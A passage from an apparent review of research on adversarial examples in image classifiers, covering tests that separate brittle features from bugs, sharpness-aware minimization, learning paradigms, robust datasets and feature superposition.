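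No one appears to have independently replicated these shares or published criticism of them so far, and they may not hold for larger datasets. In ImageNet experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, a repeated-step attack aimed at the least likely class transferred poorly even at 16/255. Only 13% to 15% of the examples that fooled one Inception v3 also fooled another trained from a different random start, compared with 56% to 58% for a one-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that repeated-step attacks may overfit to one network's parameters. An example that fails to transfer can still score well above 0.10, but these rates give reason to doubt that strong attacks find bugs as rarely on ImageNet as they seem to on CIFAR-10.

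## Random image changes and sharp loss as signs of a bug

The ensemble shift score requires several extra networks, and it can mistake a feature for a bug if only some of them learned it. Crawford and colleagues report two signs of a bug that can be checked with only the attacked network. Non-transferring adversarial examples usually stop working after a small random change to the image, and they seem to lie where the loss is unusually sharp. A training method that flattens the loss makes examples with low shift scores much rarer, but researchers disagree about why.

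### Patterns that survive a crop or a flip

Image classifiers usually train on randomly altered copies of their images, a practice called data augmentation. Crawford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with random horizontal flips, crops, colour changes and rotations of up to 2 degrees. A pattern that predicts "cat" only at one exact position or shade is of little use during training, because the random changes keep moving or recolouring it. The network should therefore learn to rely on patterns that survive these changes.

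But augmentation only affects how the network uses patterns that occur in the training images. Suppose an image has two values, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0.3 for cats and both −0.3 for dogs, and a flip swaps them. The network computes

s = x₁ + x₂ + 10·(x₁ − x₂)

and answers "cat" if s is positive. The last term is zero for every natural image, flipped or not, so training with flips does nothing to remove it. An attacker who may change each value by 0.05 turns a cat into (0.25, 0.35), which lowers the score from 0.6 to −0.4. Flipping the altered image gives (0.35, 0.25) and a score of 1.6, so the answer is "cat" again. An attacker with a larger budget could use the real pattern and lower both values to −0.1. The score is then −0.2, and a flip doesn't change it.

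To test this on real networks, Crawford and colleagues made two sets of adversarial images with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, one with ordinary targeted PGD and the other with Nakkiran's method, which prevents transfer. They then applied to the images the same kinds of random change that the network had seen in training.

| Adversarial images | Network gives target class | Network gives true class |
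|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary PGD, after random changes | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-transferring | 98.1% | 2.4% |
| Non-transferring, after random changes | 3.9% | 85.7% |

(The two figures for unchanged non-transferring images add up to slightly more than 100%, so one of them must be a little off.)

Random changes left ordinary PGD almost as effective but undid most of the non-transferring attacks. After the changes, the network classified 85.7% of the images from the non-transferring attacks correctly, not far below its 94.1% accuracy on unaltered photographs.

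Some of the contrast may come from differences in the network's confidence. At 16/255, ordinary PGD has far more budget than it needs, so it can make the network highly confident in the target class. Nakkiran's attack must also keep an ensemble predicting the true class, and may leave the attacked network only slightly more confident in the target than in other classes. Such a small margin is easy to reverse, whatever produced it. Comparing images on which the network is equally confident would control for this.

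The result also doesn't show how low-scoring examples from ordinary PGD behave. Those are common at 1/255 but almost absent at 8/255. An image that barely crosses the boundary at 1/255 might well return to its true class after a small rotation, even if the attack changed a real feature.

Crawford and colleagues suggest this test could be an alternative to their ensemble score, but they warn that it works only for networks trained with augmentation and depends heavily on how strong the augmentation is. A network that has never seen an upside-down ship may fail to recognise one, even though the shape of a ship is a good feature.

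### Sharp and flat loss

A minimum of the loss is sharp if small changes to the input raise the loss a lot, and flat if they barely raise it. Suppose the loss for the target class is 0.01 at an adversarial example and rises by ½·c·r² at distance r, where c is the curvature. With cross-entropy, the probability of the target class is e^(−loss), so it starts at 99%. At a distance of 0.1, it falls to 98% if c is 2 and to 36% if c is 200. Small random changes are therefore much more likely to undo an adversarial example at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

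Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around three images, moving each one along two random directions. For a natural photograph they used the loss for the true label, and for adversarial examples the loss for the target label. The example with a high ensemble shift score had a surface about as curved as the photograph's. The low-scoring one sat in a narrow, steep pit. (One sentence of the paper places bugs in areas of "low curvature", but its plots and the rest of its argument require the opposite.)

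Three example surfaces are weak evidence for a general rule, and plots like these can mislead. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes small flat patches surrounded by sharp loss. An adversarial example in such a patch looks stable up close but is overfitted to the attacked network.

Sharpness also depends strongly on confidence. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights of a network's last layer. For one image, their measure is

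κ = ‖w‖² · Σ p_j(1 − p_j) · Σ φ_i²

where w is the last layer's weights, p_j is the probability of class j, and φ_i are the activations that enter the layer. With two classes, the middle factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure, even if it is sure of the wrong answer.

Walter and colleagues then tracked this measure during a ten-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255. Sharpness rose at first, peaked where the network's prediction changed, and fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. They call these flat regions of confident error the "Uncanny Valley". A strong attack would therefore usually end in a flat region and a weak one in a sharp region, whether or not either attack used a feature.

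Walter and colleagues changed the sharpness without changing any classification by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant. If the constant is 2.5, a lead of 4 for one class over another becomes a lead of 10, and κ falls about sixtyfold. Every adversarial example still works because the highest-scoring class stays the same. The augmentation test is safer in this respect because it depends only on which class the network chooses.

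### Training for a flat loss

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training method that looks for weights around which the loss stays low. Researchers developed it to improve accuracy on new data, not to resist attacks. It solves

min over w of E[ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v, x, y) ]

where w is the network's weights, v is a change to them, ρ is the largest change allowed, and E is the average over training images x with labels y. Adversarial training has almost the same formula, but the inner maximum is over changes to the image:

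min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, each SAM update first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights, and takes an ordinary training step with that gradient.

A network with a single weight and two minima shows the effect. Near w = 0 the loss is 50w², and near w = 2 it is 0.1 + 0.5(w − 2)². Ordinary training favors the first minimum, where the loss is zero. SAM favors the second, because the worst loss within ρ = 0.1 of the minimum is 0.5 for the first and 0.105 for the second.

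Crawford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 and its ensemble with SAM, using ρ = 0.3, and repeated their PGD measurements.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary / SAM | Score below 0.01, ordinary / SAM | Score below 0.10, ordinary / SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% / 79.1% | 23.1% / 0.5% | 64.3% / 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% / 7.5% | 14.3% / 0.5% | 39.6% / 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% / 0.7% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 14.5% / 3.8% |
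| 8/255 | 0.7% / 0.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.2% |

On SVHN with ρ = 0.1, the share below 0.10 at a budget of 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and accuracy under attack rose from 47.7% to 64.0%.

Assuming the SAM network is as accurate as the ordinary one on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, adversarial examples scoring below 0.10 at 1/255 fall from about 18% of all test images with the ordinary network to 4% with SAM, while successful attacks with higher scores stay at 10% or 11%. Nearly all the gain in robustness comes from having fewer low-scoring examples, as expected if SAM removed bugs and left features alone.

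At 3/255, low-scoring examples fall from about 36% of the test set to 14%, but accuracy under attack rises by less than four percentage points. On most of the images where PGD no longer finds a low-scoring example, it apparently finds a higher-scoring one instead. Engstrom and colleagues predicted this, arguing that fixing bugs would leave the brittle features in place.

SAM may remove bugs partly by making a network memorise fewer wrong labels, because memorising them can itself make the network fragile. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that found SAM-trained networks more resistant to label noise.

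### Fewer bugs or sturdier features?

In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) argue instead that SAM helps because it makes a network put more weight on robust features, as adversarial training does but more gently. Three of them had already reported the gain in robustness in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023).

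On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that SAM raised a network's accuracy under a PGD attack at 1/255 from 37.9% to 56.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images went from 94.5% to 94.7%. Adversarial training reached 81.8% under the same attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 84.5%.

The intuition comes from a single linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, and changing the weights by V adds Vx. Later layers that tolerate one kind of disturbance should therefore tolerate the other.

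They also prove a result for a small model. One input, x₁, matches the label (+1 or −1) with probability p and is too large for the attacker to reverse. The other n inputs are noisy, and each has an average of only η times the label, so an attacker can reverse them. The theorem concerns W_R, the weight on the robust input divided by the total weight on the brittle ones:

- Ordinary training gives W_R = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη).
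- Adversarial training with budget ε replaces η with η − ε, which makes W_R larger.
- SAM with a small radius ρ multiplies the ordinary value by about 1 + ⅔ρ².

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight on the robust input, while SAM with a radius of 0.3 increases it by 6%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis covers only a simple model and does not carry over directly to deep networks. A bigger problem is that every input in this model is useful, so SAM has no useless direction to suppress and the theorem can't distinguish between the two explanations.

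Crawford and colleagues answer with their measure of the smallest change along the ensemble's gradient that fools the attacked network. If SAM made a network rely on sturdier features, this distance should grow. The average L2 distances were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SAM | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial | 1.61 | 1.03 |

SAM did not increase the distance on either dataset, while adversarial training increased it more than fourfold on CIFAR-10. This also suggests why SAM does not reduce accuracy. Adversarial training makes a network stop using brittle features that help it classify ordinary images, but a network can stop using a useless direction without becoming less accurate.

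The figures of Zhang and colleagues are compatible with this reading. Their L2 tests used a budget of 32/255 (about 0.13), a third of the average distance at which Crawford and colleagues could fool a network through shared features. Most of the robustness that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore at budgets where bugs matter most.

However, the measurement could miss a modest change in feature robustness. In a linear model, the distance needed along the ensemble's gradient is inversely proportional to the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the attacked network's own. If SAM makes separately trained networks more alike and raises this cosine from 0.5 to 0.6, the distance falls by a sixth, which would offset a 20% gain in feature robustness. A higher cosine could not plausibly offset a fourfold gain. The reply is therefore strong evidence that SAM does not work as adversarial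 training does, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect on features.

### Flat loss and transfer

There is independent evidence that SAM makes networks more alike. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares how well adversarial examples transfer from networks trained in different ways. With targeted PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, examples made on ordinary networks fooled a separate ResNet50 39.4% of the time, while examples made on SAM-trained networks fooled it 74.7% of the time. For a VGG16, the rates were 32.7% and 65.7%.

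This result supports Crawford and colleagues' argument, because they also trained their ensemble with SAM. The networks tested in the 2023 experiments had ordinary training, and some had a different architecture, so attacks on a SAM-trained network evidently exploit more of what ordinary networks also respond to. This counts against the possibility that low scores became rarer simply because SAM-trained networks share more quirks with each other.

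In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) also found that adversarial examples transfer better from SAM-trained networks, and their work weakens the idea that robust features are the reason. Earlier researchers had noticed better transfer from networks whose training stopped early, and suggested that networks learn robust features first and brittle ones later. If so, a network that can learn only brittle features should become a better source of transferable examples as training continues.

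Gubri and colleagues tested this with datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had built to contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. Adversarial examples from networks trained on either kind of dataset transferred best at around the same stage of training, then transferred less well. On ordinary CIFAR-10, transfer peaked just after the learning rate (the size of the training steps) dropped, when the loss also became flatter in the space of weights. Gubri and colleagues conclude that longer training takes the network into "deep, sharp holes", where what it has learned is too specific to transfer well.

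A flat loss does not guarantee transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* measures how smooth a network's loss is with respect to its input and how closely its gradient aligns with another network's. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of each label, made the loss smoother but cut the transfer rate to ResNet50 at 8/255 from 39.4% to at most 13.5%, because the gradients no longer matched. On CIFAR-10, a direct penalty on the input gradient smoothed the loss much more than SAM did, yet SAM gave better targeted transfer in all twelve comparisons. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty usually gave better transfer.

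Flatness can also help transfer for a reason unrelated to bugs. *LGV* (2022) proposes that two networks have loss surfaces of similar shape, slightly shifted relative to each other. In the earlier example, suppose that the second network's minimum lies 0.1 away from the first's. The second network then gives the target class a probability of 98% for an adversarial example at the flat minimum, and 36% for one at the sharp minimum. Both examples could rely on the same useful feature. On this account, sharp and flat examples differ in degree, and sharpness alone doesn't prove that there is a second kind of weakness.

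SAM's effects are therefore stronger evidence for two weaknesses than the shape of the loss is. SAM nearly eliminates the lowest-scoring examples but barely changes the distance to shared features, while adversarial training changes that distance a lot. A single scale of robustness would not easily explain this pattern. But the evidence still depends on using the ensemble to define what counts as a feature. Running the relabelled-dataset test on perturbations at 1/255 from an ordinary network and from a SAM-trained one would avoid that. If SAM removes useless directions, a new network should learn more from the SAM-trained network's perturbations.

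## Whether non-robust features depend on the learning paradigm

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from networks that learned to predict labels. Mouton and colleagues extended the relabelled-dataset test to medical images, but their networks were classifiers too. If a brittle pattern helps only networks trained in this way, it may be a by-product of the training rather than a real property of cats and trucks. Li and colleagues made this argument in 2023, in three steps:

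1. A real feature should help under every learning paradigm, not just one.
2. Non-robust features help in supervised classification but much less under other paradigms.
3. Non-robust features are therefore shortcuts of one paradigm, not real features.

### Four paradigms and a common measure

Supervised classification trains a network on labeled images to raise the score of each image's correct class. The other three paradigms that Li and colleagues tested are self-supervised, so the training signal comes from the images themselves, without labels.

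Contrastive learning makes two copies of each image and randomly alters both, for instance by cropping them and changing their colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists more alike for copies of the same image and less alike for different images. Masked-image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion training adds random noise to an image and trains the network to predict the noise, which can then be subtracted.

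A self-supervised network doesn't output classes, so researchers usually compare such networks by linear probing. They freeze the trained network, called the encoder, and train a linear classifier on its activations using labeled data. The classifier's accuracy shows how easily the classes can be predicted from what the encoder has learned.

Li and colleagues treat a feature g as a filter on the images of a dataset D. Its relative usefulness under a paradigm T is

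RU(g, D, T) = U(g, D, T) / U(D, T)

where U(g, D, T) is the test accuracy of the best linear classifier on an encoder that T has trained on the filtered images, and U(D, T) is the same accuracy with unfiltered images. Cross-paradigm relative usefulness is the smallest RU over all the paradigms tested.

### A large gap outside supervised learning

In practice, the "filter" is a dataset that Li and colleagues constructed using a method from the 2019 paper. They start with one image, say of a truck, and pick another at random, say of a cat. They then adjust the truck image until a trained network's last-layer activations are close to those for the cat, and label the result "cat". For the non-robust dataset, they use an ordinary network and limit the change to an L2 norm of 0.5, so the result still looks like a truck. For the robust dataset, they use an adversarially trained network and don't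 limit the change, so the result looks like a cat.

They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and trained encoders under all four paradigms. These are the relative usefulness scores:

| Dataset | Features | Masked-image | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Reported worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
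| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.134 |

On CIFAR-10, non-robust features were slightly more useful than robust ones for supervised learning, and much less useful for everything else. (The Tiny-ImageNet worst cases don't match the definition, since the lowest scores in those rows are 0.691 and 0.074. Using those instead would widen the gap.)

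Li and colleagues describe the non-robust features as "largely useless" outside supervised learning. That is reasonable for Tiny-ImageNet but too strong for CIFAR-10. Elsewhere, they report that a contrastive encoder reaches 78.5% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. If that is the right baseline, a relative usefulness of 0.433 means an accuracy of about 34%, more than three times chance.

### Predictive patterns that a training objective ignores

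The first premise is a proposal about how to use the word "real", and it excludes some patterns that exist in the data. Suppose an image has two values. The first, x₁, is +1 if the animal faces left and −1 if it faces right. The second, x₂, is +0.01 for 80% of cats and −0.01 for 80% of dogs. A network is trained to fill in missing values, with squared error as its loss. If it has no information and predicts zero, its error is 1 for x₁ and 0.0001 for x₂. Learning about x₁ therefore lowers the loss up to 10,000 times as much as learning about x₂.

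A network with limited capacity will represent x₁ and drop x₂, because x₂ is too faint to have much effect on the objective. A linear classifier on top of that network will be no better than chance at telling cats from dogs, even though x₂ predicts the correct label for 80% of animals, including new ones.

Contrastive learning can even ignore features that people use. If training randomly changes the colours of each copy of an image, the encoder does better if it gives the same output for a green frog and a purple one. Colour may then score poorly as a feature, although green is decent evidence that an image shows a frog.

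Taking the worst case also makes the result depend on which paradigms are included, since adding a paradigm can lower the score but not raise it. With only supervised and diffusion training, the non-robust features would score 0.512 on CIFAR-10 instead of 0.307.

Li and colleagues have a point that robust features are more general. These features kept at least two thirds of their usefulness under every paradigm, and a pattern that helps with many tasks is more likely to be one a person would recognise. But a narrow pattern can still carry predictive signal, and in that sense it is not a bug. The supervised networks trained on non-robust CIFAR-10 images kept 91% of the usual accuracy on natural test images, which required real information about the classes.

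### Labels that contradict the picture

Li and colleagues' test of the second premise puts the self-supervised encoders at a disadvantage. In the non-robust dataset, an image labeled "cat" may look like an ordinary truck with a faint perturbation. A masked-image encoder learns to fill in missing pieces of the truck and is not given the label. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the same dataset to predict the label from the encoder's activations. If the encoder has represented the truck well and discarded the perturbation as noise, those activations contain almost nothing the classifier can use to predict "cat".

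The same encoder would do well on the robust dataset, where, unlike in the non-robust dataset, the label matches the visible picture. This difference in labels partly explains the gap between 0.307 and 0.896 for masked-image modelling. A supervised network doesn't have this disadvantage, because training on the labels makes it amplify any pattern that predicts them, however faint.

A fairer test would train the self-supervised encoder on ordinary photographs and use the relabelled images only for the linear classifier. If the encoder responds to the non-robust features at all, the classifier could learn to use them.

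A second bias is that Li and colleagues extracted the non-robust features in their main experiment from a supervised network. The perturbations contain whatever features that network used, so it isn't surprising that another supervised network benefits most from them.

### Features extracted from self-supervised encoders

Li and colleagues checked this by extracting non-robust features from the three kinds of self-supervised encoder as well. In one version they started from random noise instead of photographs, so no visible picture contradicted the label. The table gives the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10%.

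| Features extracted from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image encoder | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion encoder | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The first row is the best evidence for their view. The contrastive features supported 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under supervised learning. The supervised network was trained with labels and could use any pattern that predicted them, so its low accuracy can't be explained by a training objective that doesn't use labels.

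The other two rows show much less. The masked-image features gave only 22.2% accuracy under their own paradigm, so there was little to transfer, and they did almost as well under contrastive learning. Starting from noise also makes learning harder in general. When Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary supervised network to build non-robust datasets, accuracy was 45.6% starting from noise and 87.7% starting from photographs. They suggested that the noise images were too unlike the test images.

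When Li and colleagues started from photographs, the contrastive features gave 41.8% accuracy under contrastive learning and 22.2% under supervised learning, so the supervised network still learned something from them.

These results also change the conclusion, because if every paradigm has brittle features that work best for it, non-robust features are not peculiar to supervised learning. Whether a brittle feature is useful then depends on the learner as well as the data. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for this when they said that some models might never learn a given pattern.

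### Transfer between paradigms

If non-robust features are specific to one learning paradigm, adversarial examples should transfer poorly to others. Li and colleagues put a linear classifier on each encoder, attacked the classification loss, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other models. The examples transferred well between a supervised ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, but poorly between paradigms, even when both networks were ResNets. The researchers concluded that the paradigm matters much more than the architecture.

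They also tested whether attacks carry over between training objectives, with similar results. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. But the attack on the contrastive loss was weak partly because that loss includes random changes to the image and an extra block of layers that the classifier doesn't use. Without these two components, the attack lowered accuracy to 59.8%. An attack that pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value lowered accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between paradigms "is not absolute".

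Later work on large pretrained models is harder to reconcile with poor transfer. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, trained a network to produce perturbations that disrupt the activations of two self-supervised encoders, DINO and MAE. Both encoders were trained without labels, DINO by matching different views of an image and MAE by filling in masked patches. On ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 10/255, perturbations based on either encoder alone made a supervised ResNet-50 misclassify more than half of the images, and perturbations based on both raised this to about four fifths.

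In tests by Wu and colleagues, most attacks built on a supervised vision transformer fooled the supervised ResNet-50 less often than attacks built on DINO or MAE transformers of the same design, and one did about as well. If the learning paradigm were decisive, the attacks built on the supervised transformer should have fooled the ResNet-50 more often.

This shows that poor transfer between paradigms is not a general rule, but it doesn't fully refute Li and colleagues, who mostly used perturbations of 4/255. The perturbations here were larger, and the attack only had to produce some wrong answer. It could do that by damaging textures that every network relies on, without adding brittle features of another class.

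Two other studies suggest that whether attacks transfer depends more on how similar the models are than on their learning paradigm. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested attacks on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using the image encoder CLIP-L/14. Attacks worked best when the attacker used the same encoder. They were weaker with DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, and with SigLIP, which like CLIP learns from images with captions. They were also weaker with a smaller version of CLIP, trained in the same way as the one in LLaVA. So a drop in transfer is not enough to show that two paradigms learn different features.

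*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) similarly distinguishes attacks on a model's input data from attacks on its internal representations. Attacks on input data usually transferred between models. Attacks on representations transferred when the models' representations had a similar geometry, but usually failed otherwise. Different training objectives could cause a mismatch in geometry, but so could different architectures or random starting weights.

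Self-supervised models are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one on ImageNet. The supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to an average of 34.5% across several attacks, a relative loss of 55%. The most robust self-supervised network, MoCoV3, fell from 74.6% to 40.5%, a relative loss of 46%. The least robust, SwAV, lost 57%, slightly more than the supervised network.

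Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models are generally more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet, and their averages support this for most of the seven self-supervised models. But the advantage is modest, and it largely disappeared when they used the encoders to segment or detect objects. If brittle features were mainly shortcuts learned through supervised training, training without labels should have improved robustness much more. The results are compatible with the weaker claim that each paradigm has its own brittle features.

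### One-class classification

Researchers can also look for task-dependent features by changing the task instead of the training objective. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise drones and reject everything else, including kinds of object that were not in the training set. Each network had a small trainable classifier on top of a frozen encoder pretrained on ImageNet, which was either MobileNetV3-small, EfficientNetB0 or ResNet18.

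Lau and colleagues then ran the random-target version of the relabelled-dataset test, with "drone" and "not drone" as the labels. With L-infinity budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, new models based on MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 classified other perturbed images almost perfectly, while models based on EfficientNetB0 did no better than chance. They conclude that networks sometimes learn features that are neither robust nor useful.

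That would be direct evidence for bugs, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Its main measurement used perturbed test images, and a pure bug can also produce a perfect score on those images, because a new model can learn a meaningless value that the attack always raises for "drone". Only accuracy on natural images can show whether the model has learned anything about drones.

Lau and colleagues also tested the new models on natural images. With a budget of 0.5, all of them were at chance, including those that had been almost perfect on perturbed images. Smaller budgets gave better results. Chance accuracy is what we would expect if the perturbations were bugs, but a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every pixel value by half of the full brightness range. A model trained on such heavily distorted images may fail on natural ones whatever the perturbations contain.

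The EfficientNetB0 result is odd for a different reason. The new model apparently used the same frozen encoder as the attacked one. If so, the attacked model's classifier already separates the perturbed images on which the attack succeeded, and the new model's failure to separate them suggests a problem with the attack or the training rather than a useless feature. At the more usual perturbation budget of 4/255, the EfficientNetB0 models did better than chance.

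The new models were also trained with standard supervised learning. The study therefore provides weak evidence about bugs and little evidence about learning paradigms.

### Robust datasets under stronger attacks

Li and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary training on the robust dataset makes a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had reported accuracies of 48.2% and 21.9% against L2 attacks with budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, compared with 82.5% and 70.9% for adversarial training. If the robustness isn't real, removing brittle features from the data is not enough to make a network robust, and some of the vulnerability must come from the model.

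Tsilivis, Su and Kempe had already raised this doubt in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022). They built a robust version of CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained ResNet50 and trained four kinds of network on it. They then attacked the networks at 8/255 with PGD and with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which don't need gradients.

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
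|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet | 51.6% | 25.6% | 0.0% |
| VGG11 | 61.6% | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| ResNet20 | 66.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The small network seemed almost immune to PGD, yet AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the networks were extremely confident about nearly every image, which leaves PGD with hardly any gradient to follow. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. That probability is about 0.018 when the gap is 4 but only about two billionths when the gap is 20, and rounding errors can then hide the direction that PGD needs.

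Li and colleagues found the same problem at a perturbation size of 4/255. Accuracy was about 18% under PGD and between 0.4% and 3.5% under AutoAttack, depending on the version of the paper. Encoders trained on robust datasets with the three self-supervised paradigms did no better, with accuracy under 3%. Masked-image and diffusion encoders trained on ordinary images did about as well, so the robust data did not help.

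A later revision of the paper weakens the claim about supervised learning. Random flips and crops during training raised a supervised network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.3% to 12.4% for L-infinity attacks, and from 8.2% to 19.5% for L2 attacks. The revised abstract limits the description "largely non-robust" to self-supervised encoders, whereas the original applied it to networks trained on robust features in general.

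Independent tests support the higher figures. In *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and trained it further on the robust dataset that the 2019 team released. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.4% at 2/255 and 14.6% at 4/255, compared with 6.3% and 0.02% with ordinary data.

Wu and colleagues then built a dataset to make ordinary training produce a robust network. They repeatedly trained a network on the dataset, attacked it, and adjusted the training images to lower the network's loss under attack. This raised accuracy under attack to 54.7% at a budget of 2/255 and 26.8% at 4/255. So changing only the data can give a network real robustness at small budgets, although the results at 8/255 might suggest otherwise.

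Li and colleagues' conclusion holds only in part: nobody has made ordinary training match adversarial training by changing the data alone. They infer that the input data are "not the only source" of vulnerability, but this follows only if the robust dataset contains only robust features.

### Whether brittle features come back

Crawford and colleagues disputed that assumption in 2026. When they repeated the experiment, the network trained normally on robust data had 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. That network's ensemble shift scores suggested that features explained the gap, rather than bugs, which ordinary training on robust data might do nothing to remove.

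| Budget | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 42.2% | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | 8.3% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | 27.8% | 22.6% | 6.4% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% |

At 8/255, PGD changed the prediction of the network trained on robust data for about 82% of all test images. Perturbations scoring below 0.10 changed it for about 8% of the images, and higher-scoring ones for about 75%. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding figures are about 10% and 17%. Low-scoring examples are no more common for the network trained on robust data, so they can't explain why PGD succeeds against it so much more often.

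At a budget of 3/255, bugs look more important. PGD changed the model's predictions on about 42% of the test set after training on robust data, but on less than 5% after adversarial training. Low-scoring perturbations make up about 17% of the test set after training on robust data and can't exceed 5% after adversarial training, so they account for at least a third of the extra vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues' explanation fits large perturbations better than small ones, and a high score at 8/255 doesn't rule out a contribution from bugs.

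Their second piece of evidence doesn't depend on the ensemble. They built the robust dataset again, but replaced the adversarially trained network with the one trained on the first robust dataset. If this network had learned robust features, matching its activations for a cat should have produced something that looks like a cat. Instead, the new images still looked like the pictures they started from, as they do when an ordinary network guides the construction, so this network also relied on patterns that people can't see.

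Crawford and colleagues explain this by arguing that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones. An image that makes a robust network respond as if to a wheel has to contain something like a wheel, including its fine edges and textures. A network trained on such images in the ordinary way may learn to use these details, which are easy to alter, instead of the overall shape. On this view, no dataset can force a network to use only robust features, because features are "defined by how the input is processed" and not by the data alone.

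If they are right, the failure of robust datasets supports the broader idea behind Li and colleagues' paper, because the same images give robust or brittle features depending on how a network learns from them. The failure is not evidence for a separate weakness in the model.

All the networks in this ensemble were trained on the same constructed images, which may contain artefacts of the construction that predict the labels of those images but not of natural photographs. If every network learned the same artefacts, a perturbation that exploits them would get a high score despite being a bug. The relabelled-dataset test would show whether these perturbations carry any real signal.

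## Interference between features as a third explanation

Researchers have mostly asked whether a perturbation reverses a pattern that predicts the label or exploits something that predicts nothing. A third, newer explanation is that a network may learn only real features and still be easy to fool, because it has packed too many of them into too few dimensions. An attacker can then slightly change many features unrelated to the target class, and the interference from these changes adds up to a false signal for that class.

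### More features than dimensions

A network layer turns an image into a list of activations, whose length is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of these activations. A layer with 400 dimensions has room for only 400 directions at right angles to each other, but many more if they can overlap slightly. Superposition means using these overlapping directions to represent more features than the layer has dimensions. It usually works because most features are absent from any one image. For example, a photograph of a cat contains no headlights or sails.

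To read a feature, a network measures how far the activations extend along that feature's direction. If v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and a_i is the strength of the feature in the image, then

reading of feature j = a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i

The dot product v_i · v_j is the overlap between two directions, and it is 0 if they are at right angles. The sum is the interference.

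Suppose a layer holds 2,000 features in 400 dimensions, and any two overlap by about 0.05, positively or negatively. An image with four features of strength 1 produces an activation vector of length about 2, and these features typically interfere with the reading of any other feature by about 0.1. Subtracting 0.15 from each reading and setting negative results to zero removes interference of this size.

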